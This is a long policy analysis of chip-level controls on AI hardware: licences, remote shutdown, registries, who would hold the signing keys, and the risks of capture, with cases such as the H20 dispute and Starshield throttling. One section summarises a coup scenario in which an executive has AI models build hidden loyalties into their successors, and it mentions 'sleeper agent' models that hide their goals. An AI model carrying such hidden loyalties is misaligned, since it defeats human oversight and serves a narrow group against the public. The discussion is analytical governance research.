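Controls strict enough to catch all dangerous work on AI chips would also have to examine or restrict a great deal of harmless work. Supporters sometimes reply that the world already controls uranium without becoming a tyranny, and Sastry and colleagues compare the two at length. Both are difficult to produce and can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes. But uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch a power station without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work directly for many kinds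 of users. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI models have a wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

Critics add that no known technical method can single out dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. The signed receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would partly address this by letting a developer prove how much computing a model took while revealing little else, but they would not show whether the work was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie accept that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect.

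O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI could strengthen autocratic governments by making widespread surveillance possible. A regime that also licensed chips could keep those tools for its police and deny AI to its opponents, though they might still rent computing power abroad. A worldwide licensing scheme could prevent that, so it carries a greater risk than a national one of keeping a regime in power permanently.

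Supporters of this argument can accept some export restrictions and identity checks on large cloud customers, and object mainly to severe measures. They do not calculate how likely lock-in is, so their belief that it is a greater danger than uncontrolled AI is a judgement.

### How a holder could abuse the controls

**Selective denial**, in which the issuer renews everyone's operating licences except a critic's, is the most direct abuse. Slowing the critic's chips may be more tempting than stopping them. A newspaper whose chips stopped working the day after it published a scandal could report the shutdown as retaliation, but if they ran 15 per cent slower for a year, it might blame its own engineers.

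Not every mechanism lets its holder target a single user. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, which stops a chip from working unless it can show that it is close enough to an approved server. The server's owner could shut down a whole area, such as a small country, but could not single out one user within it, such as a newspaper.

**Widening the purpose** of the controls is slower. Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police can adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Chip-level controls would make such changes easy, because the regulator could send new rules to existing chips in a firmware update. An emergency, such as a reported escape by a rogue AI, could provide the excuse.

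Supporters consider this flexibility an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues argue that because researchers can't foresee every use of the hardware, they should give governments and developers a set of tools to use or leave alone as risks change. Critics fear this flexibility because nobody knows what a future government will want to use the tools for.

A rule can even come to cover more organizations without anyone changing it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a rule with that compute threshold would affect only large companies. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $3 million after ten years, and the rule would then cover many universities and small firms.

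**Seizure** requires only a list of where the chips are, not a control inside them. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry to which every producer, seller and reseller of AI chips would report each transfer. They ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse it, and say that governments must answer such questions before setting one up. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. They would require even fairly small holders to register, partly to make it easier to extend oversight to those chips later.

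*The Closing Window* (2026) connects tracking with concentration more directly. It recommends that governments locate stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad, and that new chips have to prove their location to work. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. It argues that spreading chips among many small owners would make "future consolidation significantly more challenging". These measures are meant to preserve governments' ability to restrain dangerous AI. But keeping the chips in a few known buildings would also make it easier for a government to seize a country's computing power.

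Officials would learn little from a registry about the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and whose owners they already know. They would learn most about small owners, who are also best placed to keep some computing power out of a government's hands. A foreign state could use an international registry to choose targets for sabotage.

Verification alone may not be harmless, because a government with a registry of chips could send police to them. Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-based agreement would add no direct power to restrict anyone, which is true of the chips themselves. But they also want a registry to support verification, so that inspectors can find the chips and other states can punish violations.

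### China, Nvidia and the suspected switch

Suspicion that a chip could be tracked or shut down remotely led to a dispute in 2025. In May, two members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require advanced chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The regulator also required Nvidia to submit documents, as Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

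Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. But a social media account linked to Chinese state media claimed that a hardware back door could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. By 12 August the authorities had sent a range of Chinese companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

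Nvidia's public answer included more than a denial: in the blog post that lists the uses of its processors, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that such controls should never exist. He called kill switches a gift to hackers, who could learn to operate them. He compared them with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, whose official back door turned out to have serious security flaws, and with a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He wrote that features for finding or wiping a lost phone are different because the phone's owner controls them and can choose not to use them.

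Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers. Reber also focused on secret switches that work without the user's consent, whereas an operating licence could be public and part of the contract of sale. His warning about a single point of failure applies to both kinds of control. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could approve smuggled chips, and destroying every copy of the key would stop all the chips that depended on it once their current licences ran out.

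Beijing had its own reasons to be suspicious, and perhaps to encourage suspicion in others. The notices went out without any public proof that the H20 contained a switch. A real licensing system would give foreign buyers much better grounds for refusing the chips.

### Five safeguards and what they leave open

Supporters of compute governance were among the first to describe these dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised control can entrench inequality and suppress dissent, and that companies may try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. They think remote shutdown may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They also note that even requiring several parties to approve a training run could give enormous power to each party with a veto. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise the study in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they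 disclose that several of the study's 19 authors worked at OpenAI and say it is healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
2. Use methods that protect privacy.
3. Impose controls in advance only where punishment afterwards would be inadequate, as with catastrophes.
4. Review the rules and thresholds at least once a year.
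5. Write limits on the regulator's powers into law, along with procedures such as judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

These safeguards would help ordinary users a good deal. Excluding small-scale computing would keep the controls off people's phones and laptops, although Sastry and colleagues admit that the line between consumer chips and AI chips may blur. But the exclusion would not protect a country whose banks and hospitals rely on large data centres, which the controls are meant to cover.

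Privacy protections have a similar gap. They limit what the holder can learn about the work on a chip, but a government can refuse to renew a licence without knowing anything about that work. The restriction to serious harms depends on who decides which harms are serious. Sastry and colleagues count risks to national security among them, and Vipra objects that US chip policy already mixes national security with the promotion of American industry. An annual review could tighten the rules as easily as relax them.

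Legal limits offer the best protection, but they work mainly inside the country that adopts them. A citizen may be able to challenge a refused licence in court, but a foreign government probably can't, and it has no vote for the legislature that wrote the law. O'Gara and colleagues would base control over large-scale computing on rules "agreed by democratic nations", which would leave China and many other countries bound by rules they had no part in making. At home, legal limits, including the constitutional protections that Aarne and Petrie suggest, depend on independent courts and inspectors, which a government dismantling democracy tends to attack early.

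The safeguards therefore work best in a stable democracy regulating its own companies, and are weaker in the situations that worry critics most.

### How fear of capture can undo an agreement

Fear that whoever holds the controls might switch off others' chips could also destroy the agreements that the controls are supposed to support. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out the chance that one actor will capture a system meant to be shared, but that chance is easy to add.

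Let *q* be the chance that the other side captures the controls during the life of the agreement. For a state without the keys, capture may be as bad as losing the race, which the model counts as 0. The agreement is then worth 1 − *q*, and the state will keep to it only if

P(W|D) < (1 − *q*) ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

P(W|D) is again the state's chance of winning the race if it defects first, U(W) is the value of winning, and P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. With Aarne and Petrie's figures of 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom), the threshold without capture is 0.74. If *q* is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.35, or 0.59. The state would then need about a three-in-five chance of winning to defect, down from about three in four.

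Nobody has measured *q*. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, but it is not extreme for a long agreement, since a 2 per cent chance of capture each year adds up to about 20 per cent over eleven years. The table gives the threshold for P(W|D) at other values of *q*.

| Chance of capture, *q* | U(W) = 1.5, P(doom) = 0.1 | U(W) = 1.5, P(doom) = 0.3 | U(W) = 2, P(doom) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
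| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and P(doom) is 0.1, an evenly matched state would rather race once the chance of capture exceeds 10 per cent, because the threshold then falls below 0.5. A state that greatly fears an unrestrained race will tolerate a higher risk of capture, as the middle column shows.

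Fear of capture still matters if losing the race and living under captured controls are both worth 0.5 instead of 0. With the standard figures, a *q* of 0.2 then lowers the threshold from 0.61 to 0.50.

The chance of capturing the controls makes the agreement more attractive to the side that holds the keys. If that side values capture as highly as winning the race, at 1.5, a 20 per cent chance of capture raises the value of the agreement to 1.1 and its threshold to 0.81. The same switch would make the key holder more willing to keep the agreement and its partner less willing.

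All this assumes that a state can escape the controls by leaving. If leaving would shut down its chips, it might have to stay, but it would also have more reason to refuse to join. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that a government may act on its own estimate of *q*, regardless of what engineers tell it.

Fear of capture also reduces the burden a state will accept for verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, each choosing whether to pause AI development or race. Each will accept a burden from verification only up to the difference between the value of cooperating and the value of racing. With Aarne and Petrie's figures and two evenly matched blocs, cooperating is worth 1 and racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the gain from cooperating is 0.325. A *q* of 0.2 cuts that gain to 0.125, so a state without the keys would accept less than half the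 burden before it preferred to race.

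## How concentrated power over AI would be without chip-level controls

A state that rejects chip-level controls because a rival might capture them still has to accept some alternative. Governments could let developers race, restrict chip exports and threaten sabotage, verify limits with inspectors and satellites, or put all leading AI development into one project. Each option would give power over AI to different people, and some would give it to very few.

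### An unrestricted race

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates totalled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to about 9 per cent.

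The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
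|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6 million, roughly 30 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share could become much larger within a few years.

Power over AI is therefore already in few hands, though not in one. Some developers also depend on their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it through its own laboratory. Of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, 72 per cent is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The US government has legal authority over most of the world's AI chips even without controls built into them.

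### Seizing a state with obedient AI

A race among five developers might not last, because once AI can do most AI research, the leading developer could improve its models faster than its rivals and widen its lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how the head of such a company, or of a government, could use that lead to seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

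Even dictators have always needed many people's support, because soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign and workers can strike. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that check if it obeyed one person. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders, and developers in a hurry might not decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

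A company's chief executive could act more secretly. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces the staff with AI and orders it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next, until an army installs one of the models in its weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

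A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to design weapons or hack the army's robots. It might not need to control many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. If the country leading in AI were far enough ahead of all others, whoever seized it might go on to control the world.

Forethought doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Its argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Parts of it also depend on armies and governments handing important work to such systems. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single leading project but still serious with several.

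#### Whether chip-level controls could stop a coup

A coup of this kind would depend on AI chips, so controls on those chips might help prevent it. Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power. Signed receipts from the chips would make that information harder to falsify, so an executive would struggle to hide an extra training run.

The receipts wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty, because training a disloyal model can take exactly as many operations as training a loyal one. They could help prove that the model in a military robot is the one that auditors examined. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEGs in military systems could verify which behavioural limits those systems contain. But they consider it very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping the device out when a conflict begins.

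Operating licences could stop the chips used in a coup, but only if someone outside the plot signs them and they expire soon enough. A licence with two months left would do little to deter plotters who could take a capital in three days. If the plotter were the head of the government that issues the licences, the controls would help the coup, because the army's chips would keep running while the licences of the courts, the press and rival companies lapsed.

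### Export controls and threats of sabotage

The United States restricts chip exports partly to keep China behind, so the policy deliberately concentrates computing power in one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

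Smuggling narrows the gap only a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which suggests that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips by that route. But Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Export controls do not stop an American company from buying as many chips as it can afford, so they do not change the danger of a coup in the United States.

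A state that has fallen behind in AI can still threaten to stop the leader by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats can keep any state from using AI to dominate the others. If one state seemed close to doing so, its rivals could sabotage its AI projects, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

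One clear advantage of sabotage over chip-level controls is that it has no shared key for anyone to capture. It also needs no agreement and favours whoever is behind. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, more than 60 of the largest AI data centres were operating or under construction by July 2026, and only three of the top 60 were in China. The United States therefore has far more to lose from attacks on large sites. But sabotage gives influence only to states with skilled hackers or missiles.

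Deterrence could also fail. Rivals can see a new data centre from space but not a better algorithm, so they may not know when the leader is about to pull far ahead. They could attack too early and start a war over a danger that might never have come, or wait until an attack may no longer work. Aarne and Petrie note that militarily strong states that are falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their forces while they still have the advantage. A foreign government also has little reason to risk war over a coup in another country unless the coup threatens its own position.

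### Inspectors, satellites and whistleblowers

States could also agree on limits and verify compliance without putting anything in the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposed agreements by whether they are meant to keep known data centres within the rules, keep track of new chips, or find hidden ones. They conclude that as the computing power needed to break the rules falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical.

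Known sites are the easiest to control. Inspectors could have constant access to them, use tamper-proof cameras, meter the power and network cables, and rerun declared work to check the results. New chips are also fairly easy to track at present because the supply chain is narrow. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

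Cooling equipment is the main sign of a hidden site. The table shows how the signs become harder to detect as a site gets smaller. The last column gives the time needed for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the second-strictest limit in the eight proposals, assuming that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
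|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as a 10-megawatt data centre does. Inspectors also need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

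Sales records and company documents show who owns most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave roughly a million with no known owner. Locations are harder to establish, as the data centres that Liang describes account for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, even including sites still under construction.

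A state that hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. At the speed assumed in the table, a site of 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Whistleblowers might expose it, but smaller sites employ fewer people who could talk.

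Hidden stocks of AI chips would matter less over time if governments tracked every new chip. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew equally fast, the chips that existed when an agreement began would make up 16 per cent of the total two years later. But better algorithms would let a cheat do more with the same old chips.

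The figure of 10,000 is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen if one caught the other cheating.

#### An off-switch in the building

This kind of verification could also create an off-switch. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments would move all AI chips into monitored buildings, where one operator could cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. They consider this the most dependable last resort.

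This switch differs from an operating licence in who can use it. The government of the country where the building stands can send police there, while a foreign government would have to persuade that country or attack it. Verification without chip-level controls therefore gives governments a good deal of power at home but little over each other. Rivals would get a warning that somebody was cheating and would then have to decide what to do.

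### One centralised project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that equals or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should pursue one. A project that pooled the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025 would have had about three and a half times as much as OpenAI.

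The government might not have to take over any company. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of scarce supplies and direct companies to accept defence contracts. If the project claimed enough chips, nobody else in the country could train a leading model. Legal experts disagree about whether a president could go this far without Congress or the courts.

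Almost everything would then depend on who directed the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or block the training of new models. He also proposes plans for dealing with an attempted power grab from inside. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

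Other countries would have even less protection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan how to use a decisive lead without violence and without ending their adversaries' sovereignty, but she accepts that this may be impossible. She also recommends that the project develop chip-level controls to verify international agreements, so a government could end up with both the project and the controls.

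### Whether oversight would come anyway

Petrie and colleagues claim that governments alarmed enough to adopt comprehensive chip-level controls would impose some form of oversight even without such controls. This is probably true, since the powers described above are already within their reach. But "some form of oversight" could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a worldwide shutdown.

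Most other kinds of oversight would not reach as far as chip-level controls. Inspectors and the Defense Production Act work inside a country's borders, and satellites can find a foreign data centre but can't stop it. An operating licence enforced by the chips can stop a cluster of 1,000 chips in another country, even if nobody knows where the cluster is.

Other kinds of oversight are also easier to undo than chip-level controls, because no one has to alter a chip. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to disclose the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A government can expel foreign inspectors almost as quickly.

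Rules enforced by chips are meant to last longer. Aarne and Petrie say one of their most important advantages is that no state could suddenly abandon them. A state could leave gradually by making chips without the controls, but no country can yet make leading AI chips entirely on its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately divide up the supply chain so that no bloc could ever make them alone. If states could not easily leave, promises between rivals would be far more credible than an order that the next president can revoke, but a mistake or a captured system would also be much harder to escape.

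The argument that oversight would come anyway is convincing for verification-only controls, which could replace more intrusive inspections and leave users free to refuse. It is much weaker for operating licences and enforced rules, because ordinary oversight would seldom give anyone as much power for as long. It is stronger if frightened governments would otherwise bomb data centres or build a single national project. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

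### How the verdict changes

The table gives a rough judgement of how chip-level controls that can stop chips would change the risk of concentrated power. It compares controls that one government authorises alone with controls that rival states must authorise jointly.

| Alternative without the controls | Rivals authorise together | One government authorises alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | Lower risk | Lower risk from companies, higher from that government |
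| Export controls and sabotage | Lower risk | Higher risk for countries that import chips |
| Inspections that work | Little change, or higher risk | Much higher risk |
| One national project | Lower risk | Little change at home, higher risk abroad |

In an unrestricted race, a single government that licensed AI chips could stop a chief executive who tried to seize the state. But it would also have power over many chips abroad as well as those at home, so the net effect depends on whether the company or the government is more likely to abuse its power.

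A shared veto lets a lagging state stop a rival's data centre without sabotage such as bombing, and the two states can restart the chips if they settle the dispute. Importers don't have this option when only the exporter signs the licences.

Inspections that work are the strongest alternative to chip-level controls. Rivals would already be checking each other, so licences would add little benefit while creating a new danger that one rival could shut down another's chips remotely. This would change if better algorithms let a hidden site of 1,000 chips do serious harm. Inspectors would probably miss such a site, but if its chips needed licences, they would stop working once the licences ran out.

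A single national project would already concentrate power within its country, so a licence signed only by its own government would hardly restrain it. If a rival state also had to sign, the project's director could not run the chips indefinitely without that state's consent.

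## Who holds the keys

Under any licensing scheme, a key holder can shut chips off by refusing to sign and can permit a forbidden use by signing. Someone else may be able to make the holder do either. Requiring a second signature restrains the first signatory only if nobody can give orders to both. The table compares five possible holders, assuming that chips need a current operating licence and that the same keys can change the rules the chips enforce.

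| Holder | Who can shut chips off | Who can permit a forbidden use | Who can compel the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker | Its managers | Its managers | Its home government, and to a lesser extent the governments of its largest markets |
| One government | Its leaders | Its leaders | Its courts and legislature, if they are independent |
| Several agencies of one government | Any one agency, if all must sign | All the agencies together | Whoever can dismiss their heads |
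| An international body | Its director or council | Its director or council | Member states through votes and money, and the host country by force |
| Several rival states | Any group large enough to withhold the required signatures | Any group large enough to supply them | No single authority, though rivals can apply pressure |

### What Washington can make a company do

Having the chipmaker hold the keys would be easiest to set up, since it already signs the firmware that its chips accept. But the US government could control much of what an American chipmaker did with its keys, and the government has clearer powers to stop the company from signing something than to make it sign.

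Export law lets the Commerce Department forbid companies from supplying particular foreign customers. In December 2024 the department stated explicitly that its controls cover software keys that unlock hardware or renew permission to use it, a description that nearly fits an operating licence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat prohibit Americans from dealing with a foreign government, company or person. A wilful breach is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

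In October 2019 Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts by the end of the month. It had interpreted a US presidential order against the Venezuelan government as barring it from serving anyone in the country. Adobe obtained a US government licence to continue service by the deadline, but for three weeks designers and students expected to lose their software because of a dispute between two governments. A chipmaker that feared penalties for violating such an order might also refuse more renewals than the law required.

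The government's power to force a company to sign is less certain. In 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write firmware that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would accept only firmware signed with Apple's key, so Apple would have had to sign something it objected to. Apple fought the order, and the Justice Department dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No higher court decided whether the government could compel Apple to sign. The Defense Production Act might give the government another way to compel a signature, but a company would probably challenge that too.

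These powers affect foreigners most, who would struggle to challenge a refused licence in an American court. Moving the keys abroad would help only somewhat, because US sanctions bind American citizens wherever they work. The keys would be no safer with a Chinese chipmaker, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the country's intelligence services.

A government that held the keys itself wouldn't need any of these laws. If a company holds them, it can slow the government at least a little, because its lawyers can object in public, as Apple's did. But the company has to be willing to fight a government whose contracts and export licences it may need.

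### The Clipper chip's two guardians

A government can also divide a key among its agencies so that no official can use it alone. The United States did this with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the White House announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, each useless without the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, held one part, and a division of the Treasury Department held the other. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would ask both agencies for their parts and combine them.

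The arrangement protected callers from a corrupt clerk or a burglar at one agency, but much less from a president, who could dismiss the heads of both departments. The attorney general's procedures for releasing the keys, published in 1994, also stated that violating them would not give a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence.

Few people bought Clipper phones, and the programme had failed by 1996, so nobody found out how the two agencies would have responded to an improper order. The government had been free to choose who would hold the keys, and it chose these two agencies.

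With Clipper, dividing the key meant that an agency could protect a caller by withholding its part. If two agencies had to sign a chip's operating licence, however, either could shut the chip off by withholding its signature. An honest agency could use that power to stop its own government's secret training run, but a captured agency could also use it to stop a critic's data centre. Giving one key to a court would be a stronger safeguard than giving it to a third ministry, because a president can't dismiss a federal judge.

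### Who slowed Ukraine's satellites?

When a company and a government share control of a switch, outsiders may be unable to tell which of them used it. Ukraine's armed forces depend on satellite links from Elon Musk's SpaceX. They use Starlink, the commercial service, mainly for communications and logistics, and Starshield, the government and military version, to control reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian attack drones. The US government provides Starshield to Ukraine through two Pentagon contracts that covered 3,000 terminals, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

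SpaceX has already decided who can use its Starlink network and for what. *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023) describes Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use Starlink for an attack. In early 2026, the company worked with Ukraine to cut off terminals that Russian troops were using, according to *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* (Euromaidan Press). *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that by August, Ukraine was asking President Trump to help it get permission to use Starlink against targets inside Russia.

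In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian officials reported that Starshield was cutting out on drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to slow the service had come from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president.

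Other accounts attributed the restrictions to a decision by Musk, including those of people familiar with the matter cited in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Trump said he had not ordered them and did not think Musk had either. The secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved, but Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, as Arhirova (2026) recounts in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*.

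Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announced on 24 October that speeds were back to normal. Musk then acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled commercial Starlink, but maintained that the government controlled Starshield. He said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for offensive drone strikes (KSL, *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*).

In November Ukraine reported new limits on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's satellite system. One official said the limits were making every mission fail by the third day (Ravid 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). SpaceX called the claims false and denied that it had changed Ukraine's access (Cook 2026, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*). Zelenskyy thought SpaceX had imposed the limits, even though the US secretary of state had assured him that Starshield was more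 under the government's control (Kullab 2026, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*). On 24 November he said the limits were still in force (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*).

The public evidence doesn't establish who limited Starshield, or whether SpaceX or the government made the November decision. Either could have blamed the other for its own choice. Ukraine did not know whom to persuade, and knowing who was responsible would not have helped a drone crew that had lost its connection.

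Operating licences might make it easier to tell who was responsible for a shutdown, because a chip's owner would know whose signature had failed to arrive. But if a chipmaker held the only key, the owner could not tell from a missing signature whether a government had asked the chipmaker to withhold it. Licences would at least give users some warning. A satellite operator can slow a connection at once, whereas a chip with 60 days left on its licence would keep running until the licence expired.

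The dispute also suggests that a government may not always be able to compel a company. Air Force Times' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* reports that the Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX gives Musk more leverage over national security. A government whose military data centres needed one chipmaker's signatures could legally give the company orders, but it might hesitate to risk a dispute.

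### An international holder

An international body would not answer to a single president or chief executive, but if it held a complete key, its director or governing council would have a master switch. Large contributors could threaten to withhold money until the body denied someone licences. The host country could send soldiers into the building, even if a treaty gave the staff immunity.

An international body would be a less valuable target if states kept the keys themselves. Aarne and Petrie propose a body that would set hardware standards, watch factories and keep a registry of chips, but they expect major states or blocs to sign changes to the rules. Someone who captured this body could weaken inspections or falsify the registry, but could not order every chip to stop.

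### How many signatures

When several parties hold keys, the number of signatures a chip requires determines which kind of abuse is easier. If a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* holders to run, any *k* of them can authorise a run. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign, because only *k* − 1 holders are then left.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of five holders, independently of the others. If the chips need all five signatures to keep running, the attacker can force a shutdown by capturing any one holder. The chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If one signature is enough, the attacker must capture all five holders to stop the chips, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

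If three of the five keyholders must sign, the attacker has to capture at least three. The chance of capturing exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances of capturing four or five brings the total to 0.0086.

| Signatures needed to run, *k* | Holders needed to stop the chips | Chance of a forced shutdown | Chance of authorising a forbidden run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
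| 2 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |

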